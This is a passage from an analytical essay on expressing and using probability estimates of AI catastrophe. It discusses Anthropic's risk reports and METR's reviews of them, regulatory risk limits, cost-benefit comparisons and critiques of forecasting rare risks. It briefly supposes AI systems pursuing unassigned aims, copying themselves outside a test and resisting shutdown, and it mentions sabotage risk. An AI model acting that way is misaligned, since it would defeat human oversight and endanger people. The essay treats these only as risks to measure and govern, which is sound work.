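Anthropic states the main conclusions of its risk reports in words. Its pilot report of October 2025 used the phrase "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that help bring about a catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

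Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again called the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed, though it found several supporting claims weak. The two organizations could have agreed on that phrase even if Anthropic meant 1 in 1,000 and METR meant 1 in 100,000.

METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Five weeks without one provide almost no direct evidence about a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance, which would have a 99.99% chance of not happening in that time. They are better evidence if smaller incidents would usually come before a catastrophe, as near misses do at nuclear plants.

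Anthropic's February 2026 report again called the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Criticising the argument is different from calling the risk high, so a reader who agrees with METR still needs an estimate of how large the risk is if the argument is flawed.

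By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader can tell from this that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Anthropic also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. According to the commentary, cyberattacks have no rating of their own, although they led to more of the report's changes than anything else. A board that saw only the ratings could wrongly assume that they covered every serious danger.

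A company could give its estimate in rough numbers, such as "probably below 1 in 1,000 over the next year, though we can't rule out 1 in 100". The best reason for using words instead is that a precise number would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A company with no record of AI catastrophes can't justify choosing 0.02% over 0.03%. But rough numbers are as honest about the lack of data as words are, and a reader could compare them with a limit or with next year's report.

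### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that, in most studies, giving a numerical range around an estimate did not reduce trust, and in some it increased trust. Officials may still worry that a wide range will make them look incompetent, and one study did find that ranges reduced trust in science and in policies based on it. Vague statements such as "some uncertainty" led to less trust than ranges did.

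Leaving out uncertainty can mislead people. In one experiment, people read official explanations of COVID-19 test results from different countries. The early British wording did not mention that results could be wrong, and its readers were more likely to put the chance of infection at exactly 0% or 100%. They were also the most likely to say that someone with symptoms and a negative test should definitely not isolate.

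Raftery reports that calibrated probabilities increased people's trust in weather forecasts and improved their decisions. Forecasters can earn that trust because their users soon find out what the weather was. Nobody can check an AI catastrophe estimate this way, and the estimate may range from one in a million to 10%. Readers might therefore reasonably conclude that the experts don't know, and for some panels they would be right.

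### One estimate, written twice

Suppose twelve experts, including the engineer from the invented interview, estimate the chance of the catastrophe defined there. Out of 100,000, their answers are 1, 3, 10, 30, 50, 80, 120, 200, 400, 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000. A careless summary might read:

> Experts consider an AI disaster a remote possibility (0.1%), no likelier than tossing ten heads in a row.

The reader can't tell what counts as a disaster or when it might happen. The 0.1% is the median, and the mean is nine times as high. An American intelligence official would take "remote" to mean at least 1%. The coin tosses illustrate the number but make the danger sound like a game. A better version would be:

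> The panel estimates a chance of about 900 in 100,000 (0.9%) that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, AI systems pursuing aims nobody gave them kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimate excludes people using AI to kill. It is the mean of twelve experts' private answers after interviews and a group discussion, and it rests on judgement because there is no record of similar events. The answers ran from 1 to 6,000 in 100,000, and half were below 100. Two experts' answers account for more than four-fifths of the mean. These two expect systems capable of this by 2030 and doubt that anyone could shut them down. Most of the others think ten years is too short, or that people would notice in time. The same panel put the chance of a nuclear war with the same death toll at 2,000 in 100,000. The panel would raise its estimate if an AI system copied itself outside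 a test and resisted shutdown for several days. It would lower the estimate if outside testers with full access spent a year trying to make the strongest models escape control and failed.

The mean comes first because these experts, like the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, disagree about how AI will behave. A minister who distrusts the two most worried experts can work out from the twelve answers that the mean of the other ten is about 190 in 100,000.

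The order matters because busy readers may remember only one number. Raftery describes how scientists advising the International Whaling Commission calculated a full range for the number of whales that hunters could safely take, and a cautious lower limit. Policymakers focused on the limit and largely ignored the rest. If the summary of AI risk has to fit in one sentence, it could give the panel's average probability of an AI takeover killing a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036 as 900 in 100,000, and add that half the experts gave less than 100 in 100,000.

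## What can a decision-maker do with such a number?

An estimate such as 0.38% is most useful to a government that can compare it with, say, a legal limit or the price of a safeguard. Regulators of dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades, and several of those limits are as small as the lowest estimates for AI catastrophe.

### Limits in other fields

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are normally unacceptable whatever their benefits. Risks in the bottom region, below a 1 in a million chance of death a year, are "broadly acceptable". In between, companies must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

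The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986. According to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living within a mile of a plant, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. Engineers can't measure such small additions, so the NRC also uses benchmarks for the reactor itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the American limit for aircraft.

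| Field | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British industry | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British industrial sites | Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| American reactors | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| American reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |
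| American aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |

The different units make these limits hard to compare. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year, a failure with a 1 in a billion chance per hour would happen about once every 20 years. Even among limits in the same unit, the range is wide. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

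Regulators can check the workplace limits by counting deaths. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, which helps explain why HSE writes that its limits "rarely bite". Nobody can check the probability of the rarest events this way, so aircraft makers have to argue from calculations.

For reactors, engineers compare a plant's calculated core damage frequency with the benchmark. But in 1990 the NRC decided that these calculations were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Plants get their licences by following ordinary rules on design and operation, and the NRC uses the safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. The commissioners later told NRC staff to state in the policy that the goals are "goals" and not limits.

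The NRC never managed to define the "large release" in its one-in-a-million guideline. In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support, and they gave up. They relied instead on the core damage benchmark and on a limit of 1 in 10 on the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged.

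The British limits lead to different conclusions about AI depending on which estimate is used. The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, gives each person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 2,600, which is above the public limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below that limit but too high to be broadly acceptable. The hypothetical 1 in 30 million gives about 1 in 2.3 billion a year, which would require no further action.

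However, under these limits, extinction counts as eight billion separate deaths. If HSE's limit for accidents killing 50 people became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone would be 1 in 800 billion a year, and all three estimates would exceed it. HSE intends that limit only for major industrial sites, so a government would have to decide for itself how much AI risk to accept.

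### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given harm, from a capability threshold, which specifies what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If its analysts think that a model able to guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure would increase that chance by 1 in 2,000, then that ability becomes the capability threshold. A model that reaches it needs safeguards that remove at least four-fifths of the added risk.

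The company then bases most of its decisions on tests of the model, which are more reliable than estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues think that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform these decisions but not determine them.

Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different people about different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. Dividing the questions this way would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate, but people who see only one stage can't easily judge how it depends on the others.

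In 2025, Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the chance of losing control of an all-powerful AI. A regulator would still need a limit to compare that estimate with. Arthur Compton's limit for the atomic bomb was three in a million. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03% for human extinction from AI by 2050 is a hundred times that limit.

The numbers in AI law have mostly measured something other than the probability of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold determines which developers must assess and reduce their risks, but not how much risk may remain. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities instead of probabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind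 had already published capability thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood of harm.

### One loss and three probabilities

A government without a limit can still compare a safeguard's cost with the loss it would prevent. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed spending at most $1 million to avert one cancer death. If the government values each life at that amount, an extinction that killed eight billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion, leaving out future generations. The last column shows the most a safeguard would be worth if it removed a tenth of the risk.

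| Probability of extinction by 2100 | Expected loss | Value of removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $240 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 0.38% | $30 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 1 in 30 million | $270 million | $27 million |

A $10 million safeguard is worth buying under all three estimates, and a $50 trillion safeguard isn't worth buying under any of them. The disagreement between the AI experts and the superforecasters changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between $3 trillion and $24 trillion. The disagreement between the superforecasters and someone who puts the probability at 1 in 30 million changes the decision if the safeguard costs between $27 million and $3 trillion, a range that covers most of what a government is likely to consider.

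If the safeguard is weaker, the gap between 3% and 0.38% affects the decision at lower prices. A safeguard that removes only a thousandth of the risk is worth $240 billion at the experts' 3% and $30 billion at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so the two groups would disagree about a $100 billion programme. They could also disagree about a safeguard with serious side effects. Suppose a long pause in AI development would remove a tenth of the risk but cause five million deaths by delaying medical advances. Reducing the risk would save an expected 24 million lives at 3% and 3 million at 0.38%, so the pause is worthwhile only at the higher estimate.

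Doubt about the argument behind the lowest estimate can also change the decision. If the person who estimates 1 in 30 million sees a 1% chance that their argument is wrong, in which case they would accept the superforecasters' figure, then removing a tenth of the risk is worth about $30 billion to them instead of $27 million.

All these results depend on how much of the risk the safeguard removes, and a panel that estimates only the chance of extinction leaves this out. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris propose asking forecasters how likely a catastrophe is under a particular policy and under the alternatives. A cost-benefit calculation requires the difference between these answers.

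### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the table's first column. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those who doubt it. They identify three ways a forecaster might justify a probability, and think all three fail for AI extinction.

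A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond. Without either method, a forecaster has to rely on personal judgement, and might defend it with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction from AI, and that overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score.

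Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last point with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect systematic overestimates of rare risks.

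That conclusion is too strong, because the test mixes the few questions on which the forecasters differ with far more on which they agree. An organiser could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. Out of 3,000 such events, that forecaster would expect 30 to happen, but only about 15 would, which is normally a large enough gap to expose the error. But nobody has that many questions on AI catastrophe, so the practical objection stands.

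Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers first.

They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader's comment on the essay rightly replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Putting the burden of proof on one side is a defensible political principle,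 but it doesn't make the other side's predictions more reliable.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) also replies to the essay and argues that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful for policy. Tetlock and his colleagues pointed out to Taleb that a government's spending implies a view of the risks anyway.

### What vague words lose

Officials who don't get a number usually get words instead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story and measures how much such wording reduces accuracy.

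They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded each to the middle of a band, as though the forecaster had used a word that covered the whole band. They then calculated how much the Brier scores worsened on average:

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands recommended to US intelligence analysts | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
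| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses from rounding are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. Still, the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Rounding also reduced accuracy for most kinds of question, so numerical judgements about world politics contain information that is lost in broad verbal categories.

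This evidence doesn't cover the very small probabilities in dispute for AI. Friedman and colleagues considered no scale finer than whole percentages, on which 1 in 1,000 and one in a million both round to zero. When they used the logarithmic score, they replaced every 0% answer with 1% to avoid infinite penalties. When they divided the scale into seven equal bands, the lowest ran from 0 to 14%. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 bands, each around nine percentage points wide. Forecasters also made their predictions an average of 76 days, rather than decades, before the questions closed.

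For ordinary forecasters, replacing every answer in the lowest band with its midpoint of about 7% slightly improved the median result, probably because some of the extreme answers were overconfident. The same change made superforecasters much less accurate in that band. So precision helps when the forecaster is skilled, but nobody has shown such skill for probabilities below 1%. These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that trained forecasters do well on world politics, but they do show that replacing numbers with words can lose accuracy.

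Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping the probability but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Someone might use the visible faces to put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But only one face is certain to have a star, and as many as four could, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower limit the belief and the upper limit the plausibility.

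Two experts who both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% can mean different things. One might think the evidence is complete and supports a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. The other might have almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. The second expert's answers would be a good reason to pay for research. They help less with deciding whether to buy a $1 billion safeguard, because an official still has to choose a value between 0.1% and 99.7%.

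### Ignoring the smallest risks

Multiplying probabilities by losses gives awkward results if the losses include everyone who might ever live. The loss from extinction is then so large that even a one in a trillion chance of it could outweigh every ordinary concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

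A decision-maker could avoid this by ignoring any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. The strongest practical reason is that officials have limited time, and estimates that small may reflect the forecaster's imagination more than the danger. The US Department of Energy used such a cutoff at Yucca Mountain, set at 1 in 100 million a year.

Whether a risk falls below a cutoff depends on how someone describes it. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If its developer splits that risk into 200 scenarios, each with a 1 in 2 million chance, every scenario falls below a cutoff of one in a million, and a decision-maker who applies the cutoff to each one ignores the whole risk. Stating the risk per day has the same effect, since 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 3.7 million a day.

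Regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the previous total of 90 in a million. Koessler and colleagues draw the general lesson that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. In 1985, the NRC's advisers similarly supported the principle that no single issue should use up more than about a tenth of any safety goal.

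A limit on total risk prevents a developer from hiding a risk by dividing it into smaller ones, but only within one decision. If 1,000 companies each release a model with a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe, each can truthfully call its risk negligible, though together they create a risk of about 1 in 2,000. It is therefore safer to use a cutoff to choose which scenarios to study in detail than to treat the rest as having zero risk. Analysts can include a rough estimate of the combined risk from the scenarios they set aside.

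Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, citing H. Orri Stefánsson's 2019 article *On the limits of the precautionary principle*, describe a precautionary argument for doing the opposite and treating a forecast of 0.000001% as 0.001%. With the losses assumed above, that would raise the value of removing a tenth of the risk from $8 million to $8 billion.

This rule may provide a sensible margin of safety for a single danger. But if a government applied it to 1,000 separate dangers, each with an estimated probability of 0.000001%, the estimated total risk would rise from about 0.001% to about 1%, and the government would spend far too much if the original estimates were right. The rule also leaves it unclear what to do when the precaution is itself dangerous. If a pause in AI development had a 0.000001% chance of leading to some other catastrophe, the government would have to raise that figure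 to 0.001% as well.

It would be better to ask how often forecasters who say 0.000001% should have said 0.001%. If they are wrong in this way half the time, the average probability is about 0.0005%, so assuming 0.001% overstates the risk only twofold. If they are wrong one time in 100, the average is about 0.000011%, which is 11 times the stated figure but about a ninetieth of the precautionary 0.001%. Nobody has measured this error rate, though the institute's planned tests in simulated worlds could provide a first estimate.
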